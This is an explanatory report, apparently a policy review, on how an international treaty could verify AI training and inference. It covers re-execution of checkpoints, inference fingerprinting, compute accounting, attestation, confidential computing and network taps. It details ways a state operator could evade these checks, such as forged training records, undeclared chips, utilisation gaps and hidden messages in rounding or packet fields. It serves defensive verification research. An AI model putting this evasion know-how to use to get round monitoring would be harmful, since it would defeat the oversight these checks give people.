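Baker and colleagues point out that a prover could hide fraud in the training code itself. The code could read finished weights hidden in the data and copy them into the model, and a re-run would reproduce every checkpoint exactly. To prevent this, the verifier could require the prover to divide the code into separate functions, including one that measures the model's errors, one that calculates how each weight should change and one that applies the changes. The verifier would connect these functions itself and replace the second with its own version. The prover would then have to make the fraud look like ordinary training at every step. Baker and colleagues describe all these defences as heuristic and say they have had only limited testing, so somebody may yet find a forgery that passes.

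Reinforcement learning is a bigger gap. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that Choi and colleagues' protocol doesn't apply when some of the data is unknown before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own data during training, so nobody can fix the order in advance. Baker and colleagues suggest checking instead that the prover did not rig the way the model generates data. Repeating the training run at least looks feasible. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a collaboration with a project called slime that made reinforcement learning fully reproducible.

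A recent experiment shows why the verifier shouldn't rely on summary statistics alone, even though audited software could send them with little overhead. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) ran 2,700 honest and dishonest training runs on small networks. The dishonest runs used reversed weight updates, mislabelled data or fabricated records. One check compared statistics from each training step with those from the verifier's own reference run, and the other re-ran randomly chosen segments. The statistics exposed strong tampering with the updates. But no statistical detector they tried rated a fabricated run that replayed genuine statistics as more suspicious than an honest one, and only re-execution caught it.

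Together the checks scored between 0.906 and 0.976 on F1, a measure that combines missed cheats and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect test. They rejected up to 4.4 per cent of honest runs, so a treaty would need a second check before any accusation. The largest network had about 500,000 weights, compared with 100 billion in the earlier example, so the error rates may not hold for a model that large. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as retraining the network, mostly because the verifier trained a reference network. That would be impractical for a frontier model, but each re-run of segments took less than 1.5 seconds.

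Storing the checkpoints is manageable. A full checkpoint of the 100-billion-weight model, including the extra numbers the training software keeps for each weight, would take roughly 1.2 terabytes at four bytes per number. A hundred of them would fit in a small part of a large data center's storage. Nguyen and colleagues reduced storage further, by a factor of 5 to 17. They committed to a batch of checkpoints at a time, chose which ones to check, and deleted the rest.

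### Settling a disputed re-run

If a segment fails, the prover may say that the verifier made the mistake. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for settling such disputes, designed for customers who hire several computing companies to do the same job. Each company hashes its checkpoints. A referee compares the hashes to find the first training step where they differ, then the first differing operation within that step, such as one matrix multiplication. The referee calculates only that operation and rules against any company that got it wrong. As long as at least one company is honest, the referee accepts its answer.

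Under a treaty, a neutral country with a modest computer could act as the referee. The prover and the verifier would have to repeat some of their work to narrow down the disagreement, but with 20 checkpoints per round this comes to less than 6 per cent of the job.

The procedure only works if honest parties get exactly the same numbers on different hardware. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that forces every chip to do its additions in the same order. It slowed large matrix multiplications by less than 30 per cent and made training and inference on a one-billion-weight Llama model take about 60 per cent longer. No company would want that slowdown on all its work. Running only the disputed segment this way would be more tolerable, but the original run would then have used different arithmetic, so its recorded hashes would not match.

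### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. An AI chip splits long sums into pieces that it calculates in parallel, and how it splits them depends on the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests it is handling together (the batch size).

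A tiny difference can change which word a language model chooses, and every later word depends on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when asked the same question 1,000 times, although the software always picked the word with the highest probability. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of this variation to changing batch sizes.

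An honest operator can therefore fail an exact comparison. Researchers have either allowed for the differences or recorded enough information to reproduce them.

### Checking inference despite the differences

An obvious way to cheat on a treaty that allows only inference is to declare that all the chips are being used to answer users, but run a version of the model that needs less computing power and secretly train with the spare capacity. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits, is one way to reduce the computing power needed, so verifiers would want to detect it.

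Karvonen and colleagues developed a test of whether the records are true. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software uses pseudo-random numbers to choose among the high-scoring ones. A verifier who repeats the calculation with the operator's random seed should therefore almost always get the same token. In honest runs, over 98 per cent of tokens matched. Where a token differs, the verifier measures how strongly its own calculation favoured another token over the recorded one, then averages these gaps over many tokens. Rounding differences in honest runs produce mostly small gaps, while a different model produces larger ones.

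With 300 tokens, the test distinguished a model quantized to 4 bits from the declared one with an AUC above 0.999. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest sample looks more suspicious than an honest one, so 1 means perfect separation.) The operator does no extra calculation. The verifier already has the whole answer, so it can process all the tokens at once, often 3 to 5 times faster than generating them.

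If the operator also supplies compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, two tokens are enough. But the fingerprints show only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model generated it. An operator could invent an answer, feed it through the model and get a valid fingerprint.

The test is less sensitive when honest operators use varied equipment. For one Qwen model, Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest results from two generations of Nvidia chips. The pooled results varied more, which made it hard to detect a slight change in the randomness setting, though large deviations were still detectable. An international verifier would face at least this much variety in equipment.

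### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, objects that a cheater could exploit any tolerance for small numerical differences. An operator could hide messages in variations that look like rounding errors, or slip unreported requests into a batch and blame the altered results on noise. Cankaya proposes logging five things: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the model is spread across chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. With these fixed, unmodified inference software gave identical results on repeated runs, except when it used certain routines that let parallel calculations add to a shared total in whichever order they finish.

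The verifier doesn't need the same chips as the operator. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chip types. For the most complicated part of a small Qwen model, its results matched the real chips' in all 71 million values compared. An unreported change of software or batch size usually changes the rounding errors, so the verifier can use them as evidence of how the operator ran the job.

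This is slow, but a verifier needs few samples. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 typical conversations a day from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take about three server processors, or at least ten times as many counting the extra work of imitating the chips.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a much longer list of things to record, including the order of requests and the contents of the software's caches, and warns that even recording all of them does not guarantee an exact match. Cankaya's imitation program also covers only Nvidia hardware, so a verifier would need a new one for Chinese chips.

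A simpler approach is to make the software give the same result under all conditions. *Vosti* (2026) describes an inference system that passed all 5,488 exact comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models, while the deterministic modes of two established systems, vLLM and SGLang, produced mismatches. Work on matching results across different chip types is less complete. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips, but only for the model's linear layers (its main matrix multiplications). *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids rounding differences by calculating with whole numbers, and its language model gave the same output hash on two families of ordinary processors.

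Cankaya notes that if results are made independent of batch size, the outputs no longer show how many requests the chip was handling, so the operator can add hidden ones. A treaty might therefore do better to require software whose rounding changes with the batch size, and to have operators log that size.

Exact checking is further off for training than for inference. Cankaya tested only inference, and training uses more of the routines that add in an unpredictable order. Cankaya cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as preferring alternatives to these routines for its own training. In the meantime, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) offers a compromise for both training and inference, in which exact hashes show that nobody has altered the records, but the re-run numbers only have to agree within a tolerance.

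### How many samples are enough?

Suppose the verifier re-runs a random share $p$ of all segments, and $n$ segments are false. The chance of missing any one false segment is $1-p$, so the chance of finding at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If the verifier checks 1 per cent of the segments and 300 are false, the result is $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95 per cent.

| False segments | Chance of detection, checking 1% | Chance of detection, checking 0.1% |
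|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

Sampling is therefore good at finding large frauds but poor at finding small ones, which suits a treaty about large training runs. Cankaya and Nguyen and colleagues use the same formula the other way round, with $p$ as the share of records that are false and $n$ as the number of samples. 3,200 samples then give a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand, however many records there are.

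The formula assumes that the verifier selects each segment independently of the others. If the verifier selects 1 per cent of jobs and re-runs them in full, and all 300 false segments belong to one job, the chance of detection is 1 per cent rather than 95 per cent. Drawing a fixed number of segments without repeats also breaks strict independence, but it makes detection slightly more likely. The formula also assumes that every false segment fails when the verifier re-runs it. If the prover has found a way to forge one segment that passes, the same method will probably work for all 300.

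The prover must also be unable to predict the selection. If a program derives it from the prover's own commitments, the prover can forge a record, see which segments the program selects and start again if the forgery is among them. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, tested this with GPT-2 and found that each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds, which allows 80 attempts a second. In a treaty, the verifier could instead choose the segments after receiving the commitments. The prover might then claim to have lost an incriminating checkpoint, so the rules should treat a missing record as a failed check.

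### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, a company could commit to its secret weights and then prove that a model with those weights gives a particular answer to a particular question. The company's software expresses the calculation as a huge set of equations and produces a short certificate that the equations hold. The verifier checks the certificate without seeing the weights or repeating the calculation.

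Cryptographic proofs that a computation was run correctly would remove the need for a trusted place to re-run secret work. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that these proofs let anyone check the result without trusting the hardware, whereas re-running checkpoints gives only statistical assurance.

The obstacle to using cryptographic proofs is that they take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the program itself, according to Arun and colleagues. If a training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP occupies 100,000 H100s for three days, proving it would occupy the same chips for about 80 years. Proofs of inference are not much closer to being practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that takes 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights, and another that takes 803 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion. At the second rate, a 2,000-token answer would take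 about 18 days, not counting the time needed for commitments.

Lim and Yong reduced the computation this method needs by proving only a sample of the work. They divided an inference job on a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model into 163 parts, committed to the values passing between them and proved five parts. Producing the proof took 21 minutes and checking it took 46 seconds. The first and last parts were always included, so only three were chosen at random, and a single false part among the other 161 had less than a 2 per cent chance of being caught. Lim and Yong don't claim that their version keeps the weights secret. Their proof also applies to a converted model that uses simpler arithmetic. In their tests, the converted model agreed with the original on the most likely next token only about 85 per cent of the time.

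Even a complete proof that took little compute would not reveal undeclared jobs. It establishes a mathematical relation between some weights, an input and an output, which holds whatever else the chips did that day. A company could prove every job on its list and leave the forbidden training run off it.

### Looking for the missing jobs

Compute accounting addresses undeclared work. The verifier estimates how much computation a data center could have done, adds up how much the declared jobs needed, and asks about the difference.

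Take a data center with 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. Assume that well-written software achieves 40 per cent of the peak, a share known as utilisation. In a year, the data center can supply

$$10^4\times10^{15}\times0.4\times3.15\times10^7 \approx 1.26\times10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

A forbidden run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would take about 8 per cent of that. Suppose the operator reports that the declared jobs kept every chip busy all year but achieved only 30 per cent utilisation. Those jobs account for $0.95\times10^{26}$ FLOP, three quarters of the capacity. The missing quarter is enough for roughly three forbidden runs. The operator may have inefficient software, or it may have finished the declared work early and used the remaining time for something else.

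Accounting and re-execution support each other. If the verifier divides the year's capacity into 10,000 equal segments, a forbidden run takes up about 800 of them. An operator who covers the run with 800 false records will almost certainly be caught if the verifier re-executes 1 per cent of the segments, which would require about 100 chips of its own. Baker and colleagues observe that accounting also limits the compute the operator could secretly spend on convincing forgeries.

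A sensible cheater would therefore avoid false records and exploit errors in the estimate of utilisation. In the example, an operator who secretly achieves 43.2 per cent when the verifier believes the limit is 40 can account for all the expected work and still complete a forbidden run. Estimates are hardly precise enough to rule out a gap of 3.2 percentage points. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the job, hardware and software. They suggest estimating it from similar jobs or theoretical models. If the verifier assumes a high figure, operators have less room to hide work, but honest operators who fall short of that figure will have capacity they cannot account for. The verifier could help them improve their software, although governments may dislike giving technical assistance to a rival.

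An operator can also make the declared work look bigger than it was. Baker and colleagues give three examples:

- The operator declares the same job several times. The verifier can look for near-duplicates.
- The declared program contains pointless calculations that the operator never ran. Automated code review might find them, but Baker and colleagues consider this the hardest of the three to counter.
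- The operator declares inference whose answers it can predict more cheaply. The verifier can demand the model's intermediate results as well as its answers.

Some legitimate work is hard to reconcile with the records. Training software often recalculates intermediate results to save memory, so the chips perform more operations than the model needs. The parties would have to agree on an allowance for these extra operations. Weather simulations and other non-AI jobs need separate checks. The verifier could re-run part of a simulation between two saved states, or the operator could move such work to other chips.

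The total also depends on a truthful count of the chips and their working hours. If both figures come only from the operator's software, a cheating operator can leave out a thousand chips and the records will still add up. Power meters could supply an independent figure for known sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording hashes of all traffic into and out of a data center, so that the operator would later have to match its declared jobs to that traffic. Chips in a hidden facility would be missing from the calculation.

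## What can software not prove about the machines it runs on?

The central objection to audited data-center software is that a report is only as reliable as the machine that issues it, and the country being checked owns that machine. The report also covers only the machines that run the software. A clean report could therefore mean that the country is complying, or that it tampered with the software or moved work to machines without it before it started cheating.

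Re-execution partly addresses this objection, because it can confirm a declared job even if the log came from a doctored machine. But it can't rule out undeclared jobs or hidden chips, and a compute treaty depends heavily on ruling out both.

### The root-of-trust problem

An attestation by itself shows only that something with a certain secret key signed a certain list of hashes. To conclude that a machine runs only approved software, the verifier has to assume that the key exists only inside a genuine processor, that the manufacturer kept no copy, and that the processor hashed the software it actually started. Another report from the same machine can't confirm any of this, because it would depend on the same assumptions. The verifier needs another reason to trust the root of trust, such as having built, inspected or guarded it.

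A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a state is cheating. A compliant state produces a clean report 99 per cent of the time, and a cheating state that can tamper with its machines manages it 90 per cent of the time. After a clean report, the probability of cheating is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.99}\approx0.185.$$

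The clean report lowered the verifier's suspicion only from 20 per cent to 18.5 per cent, so it was almost worthless. If tampering were so difficult that a cheat produced a clean report only 10 per cent of the time, the same report would lower the suspicion to about 2.5 per cent, even if the logging software were identical.

### Where a clean report can mislead

Altered firmware can give false information to every layer above it, and even unaltered firmware has flaws. A February bulletin from the chip company AMD (2026) lists several in its server processors. AMD rated one flaw, in an on-chip debugging interface, 8.7 out of 10 for severity. Only a "privileged" attacker, who already has extensive control over the machine, could exploit it. Few intruders at a cloud company would have that control, but under a treaty the potential attacker is the operator, who already has it.

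Altered silicon would be harder still to find. Cankaya's working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* cites researchers who sabotaged a chip design without adding circuits or changing the layout, which makes the change nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. This is mainly a concern when one side has to rely on chips the other side made.

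A state may be able to evade the agreement by keeping some machines out of the system, without tampering with anything. Suppose a country has 100,000 H100s and installs the software on 97,000 of them. All 97,000 attestations would be genuine, but the other 3,000 chips could complete a training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP in a little over three months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that progress in distributed training may let small clusters work together on a large run, so the 3,000 chips may not need to be in one place.

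Audited code may still contain flaws that the reviewers missed. Reviewers also can't examine code that the manufacturer keeps secret. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) examined the security system of Nvidia's AI chips, in which the only open-source component was the kernel module, the part that connects the chip to the operating system. The researchers pieced the rest together from fragmented documentation and could offer only informed speculation about some components.

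Finally, an update replaces the software that the reviewers approved. When AMD issues new firmware to fix a flaw, the parties to a treaty must choose between a version with a known weakness and a version that nobody outside the company has read. Attestation can also fail when nobody has done anything wrong. Nvidia can repair some of its chips by permanently switching off a faulty memory channel. The chip then works normally, but the repair changes the measurements that attestation checks. Nvidia warned that older drivers did not recognise the change, so repaired chips could fail attestation.

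A failed report is weaker evidence of cheating when compliant states' reports also sometimes fail. In the example where the initial suspicion is 20 per cent and a cheat fails 10 per cent of the time, a failed report raises the suspicion to 71 per cent if compliant states fail 1 per cent of the time, but only to 33 per cent if they fail 5 per cent of the time. A cheat who gets caught can also blame a malfunction. Cankaya thinks the agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical bug as a deliberate violation. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance on successive stages of disclosure and investigation, which must end by attributing the failure to either error or malice.

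### What confidential computing adds

Normally, whoever administers a computer can read and change everything on it, so they can corrupt a logging service by altering a record before the service signs it. Confidential computing removes this power by having the processor set aside an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypt its memory. The operating system can start a program in this area but can't look inside or interfere, and the processor can attest to which program is running there. The main commercial versions are Nvidia's Confidential Compute, AMD's SEV-SNP, and Intel's SGX and TDX, according to Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*.

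Running the logging service in a trusted execution environment is a real improvement for a treaty, because ordinary administrator rights are no longer enough to falsify its records. An operator would have to exploit a flaw in the protected software or the processor, or physically attack the machine.

Attestation makes verification depend again on the chips and the companies that make them. Nvidia offers a service that checks attestations, another that lists the measurements a genuine chip should give, and a third that reports whether a chip's certificate is still valid. If a treaty used these services, the United States and China would each rely on an American company to tell them whether to believe the other's data centers. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own governments.

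The commercial products also exclude physical attacks, the threat that matters most here. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed that they had broken the protection on Intel and AMD server processors to which they had physical access. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says such attacks remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. That December, AMD did release extra protections against a different flaw that required physical access, although its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* notes that this flaw was also outside its threat model.

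The vendors' position makes sense for their usual customers, who rent machines in a guarded building and mostly worry about remote attackers and other tenants. It fits a treaty less well, because the party suspected of cheating owns the building.

### How much would hardware add?

Lennart Heim, one of Baker's co-authors, argued in 2024 that software or firmware might achieve many of the intended purposes of hardware mechanisms. In his view, hardware adds enforcement that begins at purchase and resistance to tampering. A chip with a built-in limit arrives with the limit already working, whereas audited software works only if the data center installs it and keeps it in place. A government can order its own companies to do this, but it has no such authority over another state in the treaty.

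*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, is more skeptical of software. It argues that without hardware-based security there are "numerous low-cost methods" to undermine monitoring, and proposes a tamper-proof enclosure much like the FlexHEG. But O'Gara and colleagues regard tamper resistance against state-level attackers as an open challenge for hardware too, so the advantage Heim describes is partly a forecast.

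Cankaya's 2026 paper sets a much stricter standard, under which a party should not trust software, even after inspecting it, unless it is formally verifiable (open to mathematical proof, like the seL4 kernel) or the party made it domestically. Taken strictly, this rules out most of a software stack that the United States and China wrote together, because neither made it alone and it is far too large to prove correct. Cankaya applies a similar rule to processors, which a party should trust only if they come from its own factories, so chip-level oversight has the same problem.

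Heim and Cankaya disagree less than it may appear. Heim compares what software and hardware mechanisms could do for a range of purposes, many of which don't involve a hostile state. Cankaya asks what one state can safely believe about a rival's machine when both have the world's best hackers. The rule is an assertion in a working draft that invites corrections, and it may be too strict for a treaty that only requires states to declare their training runs. It seems about right for a halt, because a state that wrongly believed a report could fall irreversibly behind.

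### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem decades ago. They may need to confirm that a sealed container holds part of a warhead, but the host can't show them the detailed measurements because those would reveal secrets about the weapon. A device called an information barrier takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and displays only "pass" or "fail". According to the UK government's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme*, both sides need full confidence in how the device works. The inspectors have to know that the host hasn't rigged the result, and the host has to know that the device doesn't leak the measurement.

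Britain and Norway began building an information barrier together in 2007. According to their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), each country made a prototype from a joint design. A radiation detector sent its readings to an electronic unit, which showed a green light if the container held the declared material and a red light if it didn't, then deleted the data. The unit used standard parts in replaceable modules, so an inspector could ask the host to swap a module before use and take the original away for a thorough check.

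In June 2009, the two countries tested both prototypes in a mock inspection in Norway, with radioactive cobalt standing in for the weapon material. Both worked, but the host supplied the inspection equipment, and the exercise left out authentication, the step in which the inspectors would have confirmed that nobody had tampered with the equipment.

*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that, five years later, the device could now confirm in a laboratory that weapons-grade plutonium was present, by checking whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes exceeded a threshold. The team had tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and on standard samples in 2014. They also wrote the software twice, once in a high-level language and once in assembly code, to find out which was easier to authenticate. They still called the device a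 research tool and said that several factors would make it challenging to use in the field.

The U.S. Department of Energy (2017) described 15 years of joint work with Britain as a basis for developing advanced equipment. A partnership of more than 25 countries concluded that multilateral verification of warhead dismantlement was possible but challenging, according to NTI's *IPNDV Phase II Summary Report*. Cankaya is more pessimistic, writing that three decades of attempts at mutually trusted electronics failed for anything more complex than extremely minimal chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

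The British-Norwegian prototype is a discouraging precedent for audited software. After years of cooperation, two friendly countries had a research tool that answered one yes-or-no question, whereas a data center's software has millions of lines and changes every few months. But a data center can keep its records for years, and the verifier can re-run samples of them. The prototype deleted its measurements at once, so nobody could re-examine a result.

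The British-Norwegian project also distinguished trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, a judgement based on evidence. States that distrust each other can still be confident of noticing a violation. Jointly writing and publishing the software may well build trust between two governments, but it adds much less confidence unless the evidence the software produces would hold up against an operator trying to falsify it.

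### Proving the small parts correct

The parties could prove a few small components correct, such as the one that checks signatures before a program may start, rather than all of a data center's software. Testing can't cover every input to even a simple component. A function that takes a 64-bit number has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, and checking a billion of them per second would take about 585 years. A formal proof covers them all by showing from the program's logic that the result holds for any input.

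Cankaya divides the work between two machines. A minimal device, with logic simple enough to verify, checks that both the prover and the verifier have signed a program. A fast but vulnerable computer then runs the program. Neither side has to trust the fast computer to check the signatures, and the device that checks them can be so simple that little can be hidden in it.

The specification behind a proof may omit something important. The proof also assumes that the processor carries out instructions correctly, so the root-of-trust problem remains. Formal verification is expensive, though Baker and colleagues suggest that AI may make it cheaper.

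### Does AI help the auditors or the cheaters?

Both reviewers and cheaters can use AI models to find software flaws, so the number of flaws found doesn't determine which side benefits. Suppose a release of the audited software contains 20 serious flaws and the reviewers' AI finds 18. A cheater with the same tool would find nothing new, but one with an equally good tool that misses different flaws would probably find the remaining two. The reviewers therefore need a variety of tools. The greatest danger is that a state secretly has a much better model than anyone else.

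The defenders can search first. They could delay each release for a few weeks while every party's best models examine it, and keep the code small so there is less to search. They may also gain more from AI-written proofs than attackers do, because a small, simple program can check a proof no matter who or what wrote it. Reviewers then have to trust only the checker and the specification.

Attackers have an advantage over reviewers because they can keep searching a release after the review ends, using newer AI models. They need only one usable flaw, and they can keep it secret. Reviewers who find a flaw have to get rival governments to approve a fix before anyone can install it. Secret firmware also puts the defenders at a disadvantage, since the manufacturer's own government might obtain source code that the other parties can't see.

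Defences may well not hold in the long run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that current verification designs are unlikely to withstand superintelligent AI systems, because researchers are designing them for today's threats. A treaty that succeeded in slowing AI development would also slow the improvement of attackers' tools.

### Separate machines and guards

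Comparing the outputs of an American and a Chinese logging service is less useful if both run on the prover's server, because whoever controls the server can feed both false information. Each version would have to run on hardware its own side made. Cankaya proposes this for the environment where the parties examine sampled records. Each country's computer analyses the same data, and a result is released only if the two computers' outputs match.

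Even in this arrangement, a rigged computer could send its owner one bit of information by disagreeing on purpose. Cankaya would therefore limit the number of faults the parties tolerate before they investigate. There is little evidence that the arrangement works on a large scale. SAFER PATH, an earlier research design that Cankaya cites, used a small trusted component to supervise many untrusted processors, but its prototype had 30 identical cores on a single chip instead of different processors from different makers.

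Physical guarding addresses the threat that Intel and AMD exclude. If cameras, sensors or mixed teams of guards watch the servers, the operator can't open one unnoticed, and confidential computing runs in conditions closer to those it was designed for. Cankaya considers physical monitoring necessary for the foreseeable future. The monitoring would record who entered the data center and which devices they touched, and inspectors would examine random samples of the verification equipment. This is probably the most effective remedy for altered hardware at known sites, but it loses much of software's political appeal because a country would have to accept foreign cameras and visitors as well as a shared program.

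### When a warning is enough

Perfect security may be unnecessary if a cheating state wants to remain in the treaty and avoid the consequences of exposure. Cankaya borrows the idea of a "covert adversary" from cryptography. Such an adversary doesn't cheat if

$$p\times C>G,$$

where $p$ is the probability of detection, $C$ is the cost of getting caught and $G$ is the gain from cheating.

Small chances of detection can add up. If a forgery has a 5 per cent chance of discovery each week, and the weeks are independent, the chance of discovery over 13 weeks is $1-0.95^{13}$, or about 49 per cent. However, the weeks may not be independent. Cankaya acknowledges that a state can practise an attack in secret on a copy of the system, and would use it only once it worked reliably. An attack that goes undetected in the first week is then likely to go undetected in the rest.

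How reliably the software must detect violations depends on what the agreement requires. Suppose it requires states to declare their runs, and a state caught hiding one would lose ten times what it gained. A detection probability just above 10 per cent would deter that state, and audited software with confidential computing might plausibly provide this at known sites. Under a halt, a violator could gain the world's only model of its kind. If its loss from being caught were only 1.2 times the model's value, deterrence would require a detection probability above 83 per cent, and the state would have every reason to spend heavily on defeating the software.

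## Can monitoring devices be added without changing the chips?

Engineers can attach monitoring devices to a data center's cables and power supplies without changing its AI chips. Somebody still has to manufacture, install and guard this hardware, but it would work in existing data centers. It also gives the verifier evidence that doesn't come from the prover's machines. An operator who controls all the software can make a server report anything, but the server still has to draw electricity and send its results over a cable, where the devices can monitor both.

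The two main kinds of device, network taps and power meters, complement each other. A network tap copies or fingerprints the data passing through a cable, and a power meter roughly indicates how hard the chips are working. A tap on the outside cables would miss a training run whose results never left the building. A meter would register the electricity the run used but couldn't show what the run was for.

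### Following one request through the system

The most detailed plan for using taps is Cankaya's working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. Suppose a user sends a question to a language model in a monitored data center. The design handles it as follows:

1. The question reaches a group of servers through a tapped cable, and the answer leaves through the same cable. The tap calculates a hash of each batch of packets (the small units in which networks send data). It treats file transfers and other customers' traffic in exactly the same way, and has no information about where the question begins or ends.
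2. The hashes leave through an optical fiber that splits in two, so the prover and the verifier receive identical copies. Both store them and note when they arrived.
3. The prover recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap sent nothing else. It keeps the traffic, or whatever it needs to reproduce it, and writes an index of which hashes belong to which job.
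4. Later, perhaps months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends the selection through a one-way link into a sealed room inside the prover's data center.
5. The prover supplies the original data for those hashes and the details needed to repeat the calculation. Each side's computer checks the data against the hashes, reassembles the question and answer, and runs the model again.
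6. The computers test whether the job complied with the treaty, for example whether it was inference and used a permitted model.
7. If the computers agree, their verdict leaves the room. For a compliant job, it might contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about.

The process can also end early. If the prover can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the re-run gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about the job or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the computers disagree with each other, nothing leaves the room. The last two outcomes lead to an investigation, but Cankaya doesn't specify the rules for it.

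The index makes the checks much more useful because the verifier can concentrate on model answers and skip software downloads. Without it, the verifier could only ask for stretches of traffic long enough to contain some complete files. The prover could mislabel something, but the computers in the sealed room would detect the error if they sampled it.

### Why neither side has to trust the other's electronics

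Cankaya recommends putting at least three computer systems in the sealed room, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They would come from different supply chains and share as little code as possible. Nothing leaves the room unless their outputs match, so one rigged computer could not approve a forbidden job or simply send out the prover's secrets. The installation might fit in three server racks.

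Re-running a large model takes fast AI chips, and the verifier may not have any that it trusts. Cankaya's design pairs a fast, untrusted machine with a small, trusted one. The trusted machine sends only the inputs to the untrusted machine, which re-runs the model and returns its answer. The trusted machine then compares that answer with the one the prover claimed. Because the untrusted machine never receives the claimed answer, even a rigged chip has to do the calculation to pass the check.

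The verifier could instead emulate the prover's chips on ordinary processors. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues warned that emulating AI chips takes around 10,000 times as much computation, which would make it practical only on a very small scale. Cankaya's program reproduces only the chips' rounding, so it should need much less computation than full emulation, but Cankaya describes it as an unoptimized proof of concept.

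The parts that both sides have to inspect are optical or mechanical:

- Fiber splitters duplicate the signal in a cable. The simplest kind consists of glass fibers fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.
- One-way links have a laser but no receiver at one end, and a receiver but no laser at the other. The prover can add splitters to watch for light travelling in the wrong direction.
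- Enclosures stop anyone from routing a cable around the taps or sending data out of the sealed room.

None of these parts processes information, so they have no program or circuit where someone could hide a backdoor. If a thorough inspection would destroy a part, the parties can design it so that an inspector can remove it at any time and take it to a laboratory.

A rigged tap could still leak secrets to the verifier through subtle variations in the light that carries the hashes. To prevent this, the prover's relay converts the light into an electrical signal and then back into fresh light with new timing. The verifier has no reason to trust that relay, so another splitter sends a copy of the relay's output to the verifier's device, which checks that the hashes are unchanged. The prover and verifier therefore check each other's electronics continuously, and the glass is the only equipment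 they both have to trust.

### Fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves

Cankaya and four co-authors worked out the tap in more detail in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a design and feasibility study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They had not built the device, and they say the set-up still needs empirical testing.

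Their "Secure Gateway Device" would sit between a data center's outside connections and its internal network, just inside the point where the data center decrypts incoming traffic. It would have to do more than calculate hashes, because an operator could smuggle out the results of a forbidden job in packet fields whose exact values don't matter to the recipient. The gateway would therefore overwrite those fields with random numbers and release the packets on a fixed schedule.

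If one side chose the random numbers, it could hide a message in them, so the two sides generate them together. Each side first commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them. Neither side can steer the result, because each had to choose before knowing the other's number. The device prepares the random numbers in advance so that traffic doesn't have to wait.

The only speed that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues report for their own work comes from a simulation in the programming language Python, which handled about 39 megabits per second. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) could produce 200 million tokens per second for its users. If the software wraps each token in 200 bytes of formatting, the cluster sends out

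$$2\times10^8\times200 = 4\times10^{10}\ \text{bytes per second},$$

or 320 gigabits per second. That is about 8,000 times the speed of the simulation. Specialised equipment would probably close most of this gap, since other researchers have cleaned up traffic at 100 gigabits per second and a data center could install many gateways. But that is evidence about the components. Nobody has shown that one device can do all of these tasks at full speed while both sides watch it.

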